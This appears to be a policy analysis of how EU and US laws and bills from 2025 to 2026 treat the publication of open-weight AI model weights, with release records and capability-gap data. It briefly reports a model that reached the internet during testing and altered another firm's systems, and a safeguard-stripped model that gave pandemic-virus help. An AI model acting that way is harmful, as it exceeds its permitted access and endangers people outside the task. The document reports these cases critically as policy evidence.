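The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists among its signatories several companies that publish weights, including Mistral AI, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list.

PPC Land reported in 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, but he did not single out its treatment of published weights. Mistral signed, although its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had joined other European business leaders that month in asking for a two-year pause on important parts of the Act. Companies with open-weight businesses would be unlikely to volunteer for rules that they expected to end those businesses. Still, signing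 doesn't prove that a company can publish a systemic-risk model under the Code, since it might plan to keep its strongest models closed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and require a provider to change, restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum is $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation of the American state laws. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

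The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a policy of settling problems through technical discussions and using formal powers only if those fail.

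The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The drafters of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. A developer could probably publish a borderline model without immediate consequences, but a company with European customers would be taking a considerable risk.

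Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, mainly to give companies more time. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules for some high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and the rules for systems built into regulated products start in August 2028. The amendments kept both the open-source exemption and its exclusion of systemic-risk models.

### Publishing a systemic-risk model lawfully

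A developer can lawfully publish the weights of a systemic-risk model without the Commission's prior permission, but the developer needs evidence that the risks would be acceptable even after skilled people modified the model.

A developer would have the strongest case if its model gave attackers little help in a worst-case test run by outside evaluators with realistic budgets. If the model was safe only because the developer had filtered dangerous material out of its training data, the evaluators should also try putting that material back. The developer would have to explain how much margin it had left for better attack methods and how it would learn of misuse. None of this requires control over other people's copies, so premise 2 doesn't make compliance impossible.

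A model with strong hacking skills is a harder case. Under its own risk levels, a developer might reasonably judge the risk of a model like Kimi K3 acceptable, because testers had shown it to be capable of attacking only weakly defended networks and the Code is concerned with large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The AI Office could disagree, which no American state official has the power to do under the disclosure laws. If the next model reliably attacked well-defended networks, the developer would struggle to justify publishing its weights under the Code, but might still be able to offer the model through a monitored service. The EU therefore restricts such models conditionally, and the restriction will affect open weights more often than closed ones.

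The timing of the reports weakens this restriction. A developer must give the AI Office its full safety report by the day of release, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. If the office then finds a mistake, it can fine the developer but can't undo the release of the weights. The early notification gives the office a chance to ask questions sooner, if it has the staff to follow up.

A developer without the necessary evidence can also try to exclude the EU from its release. If it does so clearly, and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, the Commission's guidelines treat the other company as the provider. A notice in the licence might not be enough if Europeans could still download the weights from the developer's own page. An American or Chinese company that failed the EU's test would therefore most likely release its model only outside Europe, but a European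 company such as Mistral would lose its home market by doing so.

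## The 2026 federal proposals to test, block or penalise releases

Unlike EU officials, American state officials cannot order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give the federal government similar power: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated. Under these bills, a developer could complete all its paperwork and still have to keep a model's weights private.

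### The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risk

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo (2026), *The FRONTIER Act Explained*) starts from much the same duties as SB 53 and uses the same compute threshold. The July 2026 U.S. House text, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, adds heavier duties for two tiers of bigger companies.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main extra duties |
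|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, register, hire an annual auditor |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | All of these, plus continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to fall into a tier. The low revenue figure matters for open weights because a company that gives its models away may earn little. A start-up with $60 million in revenue over three years is far too small to be a large developer under SB 53, but it would be one under the FRONTIER Act if it had spent a billion dollars on AI.

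The verifier has to judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets this standard if it has reduced the risk enough for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it, given the probability and size of both.

The test resembles the weighing of costs in negligence law, but it is more lenient on open weights because the bill's definition doesn't consider whether there was a safer way to release the model. In the earlier example, publishing a model was worth $200 million to the public and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If publication carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the expected harm is $100 million and the benefits outweigh it. A court applying reasonable care could still object that a hosted service would have preserved $150 million of the benefit at much lower risk.

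It also sets no upper limit on risk. A model with $10 billion in benefits would pass even with a 9% chance of the same $100 billion catastrophe, since the expected harm would be $9 billion. Few people would call that acceptable, and a verifier would probably look for a way around it. In practice, people would argue about the estimates. Developers have a strong incentive to estimate benefits generously, and the benefits of published weights are particularly hard to predict because they depend on what other people build with them.

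### Publishing weights as a substantial modification

The state laws leave it unclear whether a developer that first hosts a model and later publishes its weights must publish a second report. The FRONTIER Act largely settles this, because its definition of a "substantial modification" gives "releasing a model weight" as an example. A developer must publish a new report before or when it deploys a model with such a modification. The report must include any risk assessments made under the developer's framework, and their results.

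The change must also be one that "necessitates" a risk assessment, and a developer might argue that publishing the weights of an obviously harmless model doesn't. The new regulator, an under secretary of commerce, would have 180 days to write criteria. The rule doesn't impose a waiting period, so the developer could publish the report and the weights on the same day.

The bill's list of reportable incidents causes more difficulty for open-weight developers. Under the state laws, an unauthorised modification of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. The July text of the FRONTIER Act drops that condition. If a model's licence prohibits removing safeguards, every copy with its safeguards removed is arguably an unauthorised modification, and the developer would have 72 hours to report each one it learned about. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and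 each day counts as a separate violation. The drafters could solve the problem by limiting the clause to "nonpublic" weights, a term already in the bill's cybersecurity provision.

### What the outside verifiers can do

Section 5 of the bill gives verifiers access to a very large developer's records, staff and systems. A verifier must report to the company and the government at least every six months, and recommends whatever changes it thinks necessary. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do in response, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough.

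The verifier can advise a company not to publish a model's weights, but it can't issue orders. The July text penalises a company that refuses access or fails to respond, but not one that rejects the advice. Rejecting it would still be unwise, because the company has to publish a summary of the verifier's findings, and an injured person could use the findings in a negligence suit. The verifier must also refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours if it concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

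Verifiers would have a reason to be stricter about published weights than about hosted models. A verifier loses its licence if a model it verified falls short, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company ignored. When someone discovers a new way to misuse a hosted model, the verifier can recommend a fix in time. For weights that are already public, there may be no adequate remedy, so a cautious verifier would advise against publication in close cases. The bill shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits, which removes some of this pressure, but they could still lose their licences.

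### Emergency orders before publication

Only the secretary of commerce could block a release. Section 8 would let the secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model by any frontier developer, including those below both tiers. The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, these definitions would let the secretary act on a present or impending risk of a disaster that is years away. A court might require the disaster to be closer, because the power is reserved for emergencies.

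An order can apply to particular ways of getting access to a model. The secretary could therefore forbid a company to publish the weights but let it go on selling access. The procedure has four steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. It lasts for up to 45 days.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
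3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding of imminent risk.
4. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

A 45-day delay would cost a developer little compared with training a frontier model, and Z.ai voluntarily delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks. But the secretary could renew a final order indefinitely. Because the finding concerns only risk, the secretary could also stop a release without weighing its benefits. The bill asks the verifiers to weigh benefits, but they can only advise.

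The secretary also has to learn about a model in time to act. A very large developer's verifier is already inside the company and should know about a planned release. A smaller developer's risk report isn't due until the weights go online, so officials might learn of the danger too late. EU law has the same weakness.

### Emergency orders after publication

Press coverage in July, including *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), described these powers as a "kill switch". The phrase suits a hosted model, which a company can turn off, but an order against published weights would work differently.

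A developer could obey such a restriction, because the secretary can restrict only "a frontier developer's" deployment of a model, and deploying a model means making it available to others. A company that had already published a model would have to remove its files and stop offering the model as a service. The bill doesn't require it to retrieve copies held by others.

Unless it provides otherwise, an order also covers models that anyone produces by modifying the weights, including by fine-tuning them or merging them with another model. This prevents the developer from avoiding the order by releasing a lightly modified version, which is presumably what the drafters intended. The order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who fine-tuned a copy independently would not be bound, so the provision is narrower than the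 rule critics fear.

The obligations of a hosting site such as Hugging Face are less certain. If the site knew about the order and kept the developer's official page online, it would probably be acting together with the developer. If another user had uploaded a separate copy, the connection would be much weaker.

A developer could therefore comply fully while the danger continued almost unchanged. This answers the claim that the bill demands the impossible, but it also means the power is much more useful before publication than afterwards. The July text would be safer for developers if it stated that ending their own distribution is enough. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison, so a company's lawyers would worry about the argument that copies still in circulation are a continuing deployment.

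### Two claims about the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. A draft for discussion followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. (An unrelated Senate bill with the same short name, listed in AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026), would prohibit federal agencies from using certain AI models.)

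Critics say the SAFE AI Act would require developers to get permission before publishing weights and make them liable for versions that other people fine-tune. The sponsors' November announcement, from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, mentions neither. It describes civil penalties for violations, outside checks on companies' work, and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Such authority doesn't require a company to get permission before release. Maloy's comment that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use is more ambiguous, since it could mean publishing a test or getting an official's approval.

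Hashim and colleagues compared the draft with the other two bills and singled out the MONITOR Act for requiring approval before release. This suggests that the SAFE AI Act would not create a general licensing system, so the critics' claim about permission looks doubtful, at least in its simplest form.

The claim about fine-tuned versions is harder to judge. A penalty for breaking the law's own rules is very different from liability for whatever a modified copy does. If developers had to pay for all harm caused by modified copies, premise 1 of the argument would hold and the objections to strict liability would fully apply. If developers only had to test what fine-tuning could do, as the EU's Code of Practice requires, or if an emergency order also covered modified models, as under the FRONTIER Act, the critics' claim would be overstated. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still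 seeking comments on the text. It would help if the text stated explicitly who is responsible for independent modifications.

### Licensing, a duty of care and Anthropic's draft

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. A developer could still publish weights lawfully by applying for and getting approval, so the bill isn't in itself a ban. But a release would have to wait for an official's approval, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it goes ahead unless the secretary acts. Withdrawing approval would achieve little once the weights were public, so officials would probably take longer over open-weight models and refuse them more often.

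Senators had also been negotiating a separate bill. In September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that it would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators also wanted the bill to let the federal government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. A duty of care alone would leave publishers of weights in roughly the same position as they are under existing negligence law. A power to block models would also let the government act before a jury considered the case. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far to go.

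A federal law that overrides state law could help open-weight developers, because they can't keep their weights out of a particular state. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, so a publisher could face both federal and state duties.

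Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of Anthropic's own confidential draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

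| Proposal | Must an official approve a release first? | When can the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No | Present or impending catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act, sponsors' announcement | Not mentioned | Serious and immediate danger |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | By withholding approval |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster from one of three causes |

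Anthropic's draft is the least threatening of these proposals to publishers of open weights, although open-weight advocates often treat the company as their main opponent. It was supporters of regulation who objected to the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

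Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed mandatory evaluation in 2025. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have set up a federal testing programme, partly to give Congress evidence for later rules.

### A federal review that leaves open weights out

The Trump administration has been running a voluntary safety review for advanced models. Little is publicly known about it, but it apparently excludes American and Chinese open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026), *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association against proposed restrictions on Chinese models.

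MacCarthy considers the review voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or some other intervention. Hashim and colleagues likewise describe MONITOR's approval requirement as a formal version of the administration's current approach. If both accounts are right, federal officials in 2026 have put pressure before release on developers that sell access to a model but not on those that publish the weights, which is the reverse of what critics of frontier laws predicted.

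This could encourage a company to publish weights just to escape a review. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, it reached the internet because of a mistake by the testing company and altered another firm's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would make no sense to review the first model and exempt the second. Letting more people run a model doesn't remove the risk that it will attack outside systems.

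### Whether mandatory testing is a ban by another name

Anthropic's July 2026 statement, by Dario Amodei, opposes banning open-weight models as a category and calls models without dangerous abilities "a public good". Amodei wants the government to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model is released, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would show whether open models are more dangerous, so nobody would have to decide this in advance.

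The statement doesn't specify what happens to a model that fails the test. If failure has no consequence, the proposal only requires testing and disclosure, but if the developer may not release the model, it is a conditional restriction on release. Anthropic's draft bill would restrict release, but only when a disaster is imminent.

Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt, accepts that safety testing is important but fears that mandatory testing could become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford, leaving customers with a few providers. He adds that vetting technologies in advance has tended to work badly and to help foreign competitors, and that America has usually let a technology proceed and dealt with misuse as it arose.

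The worry about cost is reasonable for small developers but weak against bills with high thresholds. A company that barely qualifies for the FRONTIER Act's lower tier spends about $330 million a year on AI, so a $1 million annual audit would be 0.3% of its AI spending. Only companies spending ten times as much would need a verifier. Regulators already vet new drugs and airliners in advance, and American companies have done well in both industries. Dealing with misuse as it arises is also much easier when a company can change or withdraw its product.

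Masnick's other complaint is that Anthropic also wants a crackdown on distillation. If tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, Masnick asks what a crackdown would add except protection from cheaper rivals. Amodei's stated reason is that distillation helps authoritarian governments catch up with American AI, which a safety test would not prevent. Anthropic would profit from a crackdown, but that doesn't show that mandatory testing is a disguised attack on open weights.

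MacCarthy goes further than Amodei, arguing that a review has no force unless the government bans models that fail it, including open-weight ones. People often object that testing an open-weight model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards. For example, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model stripped of its safeguards for help making a dangerous virus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out.

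That reply only partly meets the objection. Safeguards still help honest users, but testing a model with its safeguards in place reveals little about the copies that criminals will use. A worst-case test would reveal much more, but it would also make a supposedly equal rule harder for open-weight models to satisfy. A closed model with dangerous abilities could pass because its host screens requests and bans abusers, while an open-weight model with the same abilities would fail. Masnick is therefore right that the testing requirement isn't entirely neutral, though the unequal treatment reflects a real difference in risk.

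MacCarthy points out that American law can reach the sites where ordinary users get weights, such as Hugging Face, and the companies that rent them machines to run the weights on, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Many people think a ban on particular weights would still be unenforceable, because criminals could download them abroad within minutes. But governments ban other things that determined people can still obtain, including pirated films and, in many countries, guns.

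A ban on cloud providers works best for very large models such as Kimi K3, because few criminals own the hardware to run them. It works badly for a model that fits on a laptop. Amodei and MacCarthy both conclude that China would have to take part. MacCarthy would encourage this by making safety compliance a condition of selling or offering any model in the United States.

### When most frontier models cross the danger line

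If a conditional restriction sets a fixed danger threshold, more models will cross it each year as they improve. Eventually every frontier model might cross it, and the restriction would then effectively ban the open release of frontier model weights without any change in the law.

Suppose closed models first cross the line in January 2027, and open-weight models are six months behind. Developers can publish stronger weights until July 2027. After that, the best open-weight model stays at the same level while closed models continue to improve under their hosts' supervision. The gap then grows by a month every month, from six months in July 2027 to two years by January 2029.

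Releases may soon be blocked because of hacking risk. After K3's results on the simulated network, a strict regulator could decide that the next generation of models is too dangerous to publish. Filtering or removable modules might reduce the biological risk enough for a frontier model to be published, but they are less promising for hacking.

The limit on which models can be released can also change. If companies repair their software faster, the same hacking ability does less damage, and a regulator could reasonably allow the release of more capable models. The FRONTIER Act's benefit test allows some of this flexibility, because a stronger model usually brings larger benefits as well as larger risks. The secretary's emergency power doesn't, because it requires only a finding of risk.

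How many releases are blocked depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer may release more capable models on the basis of "demonstrated safety and contextual risk", but must withhold a model when there is a credible threat of misuse. This seems to put the burden mainly on the developer, so doubtful cases would be decided against release. Such cases become more common as models approach the threshold for withholding. At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the burden is on the secretary, so more of the doubtful releases would go ahead, including some that cause harm.

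Critics are right that a condition on release can become a ban at the frontier, even if some models would pass today. Whether this is a good objection depends on why models fail. If they fail because a test is crude or an official is too cautious, the public loses useful models with no gain in safety. But if a copy with its safeguards removed could help a small group kill thousands of people, the restriction is justified, however many models it stops. Congress could reduce the risk of needless restrictions by requiring the regulator to review the threshold every year, publish the evidence for it and consider what comparable weights people can already download.

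### The free-speech objection

Opponents of licensing can also appeal to the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and in *Bernstein v. United States* (1999) a federal appeals panel held that this was an unconstitutional restraint on publishing source code. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so it isn't binding precedent. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

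The free speech argument is harder to make for model weights than for source code. Programmers write source code partly to explain ideas to each other, but nobody writes a model's weights or can read a message in them. A court might also follow *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the judges accepted that computer code is speech but upheld a restriction aimed at what a DVD-unlocking program did.

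The objection is strongest against the MONITOR Act, which would require approval even for a model that nobody has found dangerous. An order under the FRONTIER Act would require at least a preliminary determination of risk, but a company might have to wait up to 45 days for a court to consider whether the order was justified. The July text allows an earlier challenge only on the ground that the power itself, or the secretary's authority, is unconstitutional.

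## Which open-weight models were released under the new laws

The federal bills are still proposals, but the AI Act's duties for model providers have applied since August 2025, and SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The sixteen months of releases up to early December 2026 can therefore be compared with the prediction that such laws would end open-weight release.

If the laws had effectively banned open-weight releases, the companies they cover would have stopped publishing weights while others continued. Some would have cited the law as their reason. Others would have trained models just below a compute threshold to publish them without the extra duties. The absence of these signs wouldn't prove the laws harmless, because companies rarely announce models they withhold on legal advice.

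### Sixteen months of releases

Few developers disclose how much compute they used for training, so the table gives estimates. These use the earlier formula of six operations per active parameter per training token. They assume 40 trillion training tokens, about two and a half times as many as the largest Llama model of 2024 used, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. "Covered" means above the threshold for the EU's systemic-risk duties (10²⁵ operations) or for a frontier model under SB 53 (10²⁶).

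| Date | Developer and model | Country | Estimated compute | Covered? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b | US | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | No | "Democratizing access" |
| April and October 2026 | Meta kept Muse Spark, then Muse Wonder, closed | US | No estimate | Unclear | Security and performance |
| June and August 2026 | Z.ai published GLM-5.2, then GLM-5.3 | China | No estimate | Unclear | Contributing to research, winning foreign users |
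| July and November 2026 | Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, then K3.1 Pro | China | At least 1.2 × 10²⁵ for K3 | Probably, in the EU | Spreading advanced AI, helping research |
| August 2026 | Meta published Muse Glimmer | US | At most 7 × 10²⁴ | No | Keeping AI out of a few hands |
| By September 2026 | DeepSeek published V4-Pro | China | No estimate | Unclear | – |
| October 2026 | Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open | US | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | On the EU line | Freedom to run advanced models anywhere |
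| October 2026 | Reflection AI published Beam | US | No estimate | Unclear | Customers can own only an open model |
| By October 2026 | Mistral published Large 4 | France | No estimate | Unclear | Competing with Chinese models, according to press reports |
| By December 2026 | Nvidia published Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | No estimate | Unclear | Competition, customer control and security |
| December 2026 | Amazon published Ergo | US | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Probably, in the EU | Customers want control |

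OpenAI's reason is its general view of open source, which a spokesperson gave to Axios in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Nvidia's reason comes from the July 2026 industry letter.

Open-weight release continued after SB 53 took effect, and two American companies began publishing open-weight models. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Beam was Reflection AI's first open model. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) describes Ergo as the first open-weight model that Amazon developed itself. American regulators can easily reach both companies. Reflection, for example, is based in New York and has contracts with several federal agencies (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*).

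### Which thresholds the models crossed

SB 53 probably didn't apply to most of these models. With 40 trillion training tokens, a model reaches the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations only if it uses about 417 billion parameters for each token. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of 896 specialised sub-networks, which means it uses at least 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. With that much training data, all three models would be at roughly a tenth of the threshold.

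These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards success. Developers now do a lot of it, and California counts that computing too. But for Muse Spark Open to reach 10²⁶, reinforcement learning would have needed nine times as much computing as the initial training, which seems unlikely.

The continued release of open-weight models is weak evidence that developers can keep releasing them while meeting SB 53's main duties, because most of these developers were publishing models that those duties don't cover. It is better evidence for Wiener's earlier reply that a high threshold leaves nearly all open releases unaffected. The unaffected releases have included some of the strongest open-weight models in the world.

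On the same assumption of 40 trillion training tokens, a model reaches the EU's threshold with only 42 billion parameters in use, the number Muse Spark Open uses. That match is an accident of the assumed token count, and 50 trillion tokens would put the model well over the threshold. Running costs explain the model's size better than an effort to stay under the threshold does, because a model that uses fewer parameters for each token is cheaper to run, and Kimi K3 and Ergo are similar in size although their developers face different regulators. If Meta had sized the model to stay under the threshold, it would also have had every reason to publish a compute figure showing that it did, but its announcement contains none.

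If these models crossed the EU's threshold, Meta and Amazon released them under a law under which risks should remain acceptable even after other people modify the weights. Meta wrote that it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights are open, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework. It said detailed results were in the model card and a full evaluation report would follow. These steps resemble those in the EU's Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign. Meta's account doesn't make clear whether the tests included hostile fine-tuning, which matters more for an open-weight model than any of the other steps.

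### Meta closes its best models and publishes an older one

Meta is the critics' strongest example. It published the strongest American open-weight models of 2024 and then stopped. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the first model of a new family on 8 April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect, and Meta did not release the weights.

Meta changed course in August. It published Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). In an accompanying essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg argued against concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions and called balance of power "the foundation of safety". Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI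 and Anthropic* that Meta released a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.3, in September but had not decided whether to publish its weights.

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October, as it had promised. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is the same model under a new name. Meta had just launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, but kept it closed. According to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that for security and performance reasons, Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology.

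Wang didn't blame a law. That is some evidence that the law wasn't the cause, because Meta has publicly criticized regulation before, citing legal uncertainty when it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. If Meta believed SB 53 or the AI Act had forced it to close its models, it would have had a strong argument for repeal and would probably have used it.

The timing also weakens the claim that the laws caused the change. The same laws were in force when Meta published Muse Spark Open, and the EU's AI Office had gained its enforcement powers in the meantime. The record is consistent with a narrower claim, that the laws discourage a company from publishing its best model but leave it free to publish an older one. Several other explanations fit the record equally well.

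Kitson and Constantin both connect Meta's choices with the AI Act's exemption for open-source models, which doesn't cover models with systemic risk. This is not very convincing. Meta's licence has "limited commercial terms", which may well disqualify Muse Spark Open anyway. More importantly, closed models never get the exemption. An open-weight model that loses it has the same paperwork as a closed one, so the loss can't be a reason to prefer closing.

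### How far open models trail closed ones

A ban at the frontier should also widen the gap between open and closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured that gap in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka took its score on an index that combines many tests and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

| Model | Weights published | Days behind on publication |
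|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind the best closed models. This lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index, compared with 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, and 323 for Ergo.

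The overall gap is no wider than it was before the laws, but the American record looks worse. The best open-weight model from the United States was 71 days behind at launch in 2024 and 175 days behind in December 2026. Someone who believes that American rules are driving open development to China could cite those numbers, but a critic could answer that they are weak evidence, since Ergo was probably too small for SB 53 to cover.

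 Two launches also make a thin trend, and American companies have stronger models than Ergo that they choose not to publish.

Other measurements put the gap between open and closed models at about the same size or somewhat larger. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, gives about four months, both on a general index and in the length of task that models can complete. The lag is longer for hacking, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gap wider.

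The gap between open and closed models also depends heavily on the task. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with its rivals on a public coding test, where K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's own test of very long tasks, which it keeps out of its training data, Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 and Ergo, the best open-weight model, scored 20.5. Amazon has an interest in ranking Ergo first among open models, but little interest in making closed competitors look so strong.

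### Money, hacking and export controls

Commercial strategy explains most of the record, even leaving safety law aside. A company with one of the best models can charge for it. A company that is behind, or little known abroad, may have to give its model away to be noticed. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said it was "necessary to be open right now" if people were to use the company's models (quoted in Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open, which is roughly the pattern we would expect if this explanation is right.

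Amazon does not rely on selling access to its models for its income. It designed Ergo together with one of its own chips, and told reporters that customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). Reflection's chief executive argues that customers can own a model only if it is open (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Open weights threaten companies that live off selling access. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and ruin the leading laboratories' margins.

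Meta fits this less well, because it closed its models while it was still trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Security may have mattered more to Meta, as Wang said. It certainly mattered to Z.ai when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights. If a company already withholds a model because it thinks the model is dangerous, a law requiring the same caution changes nothing, though critics may well blame the law.

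Export controls had the most visible effects in 2026, and they affected closed models first. On 12 June the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two strongest models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both off worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality. A developer can't switch off a model that customers run on their own computers. On 13 June Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 and cited the order as evidence that nobody could rely on American models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*.

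In July, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models and threatened sanctions. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, the date it had promised. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Uren suspected that the golden age of open-weight models was ending, but developers released GLM-5.3, Muse Spark Open, Beam, K3.1 Pro and Ergo in the following months.

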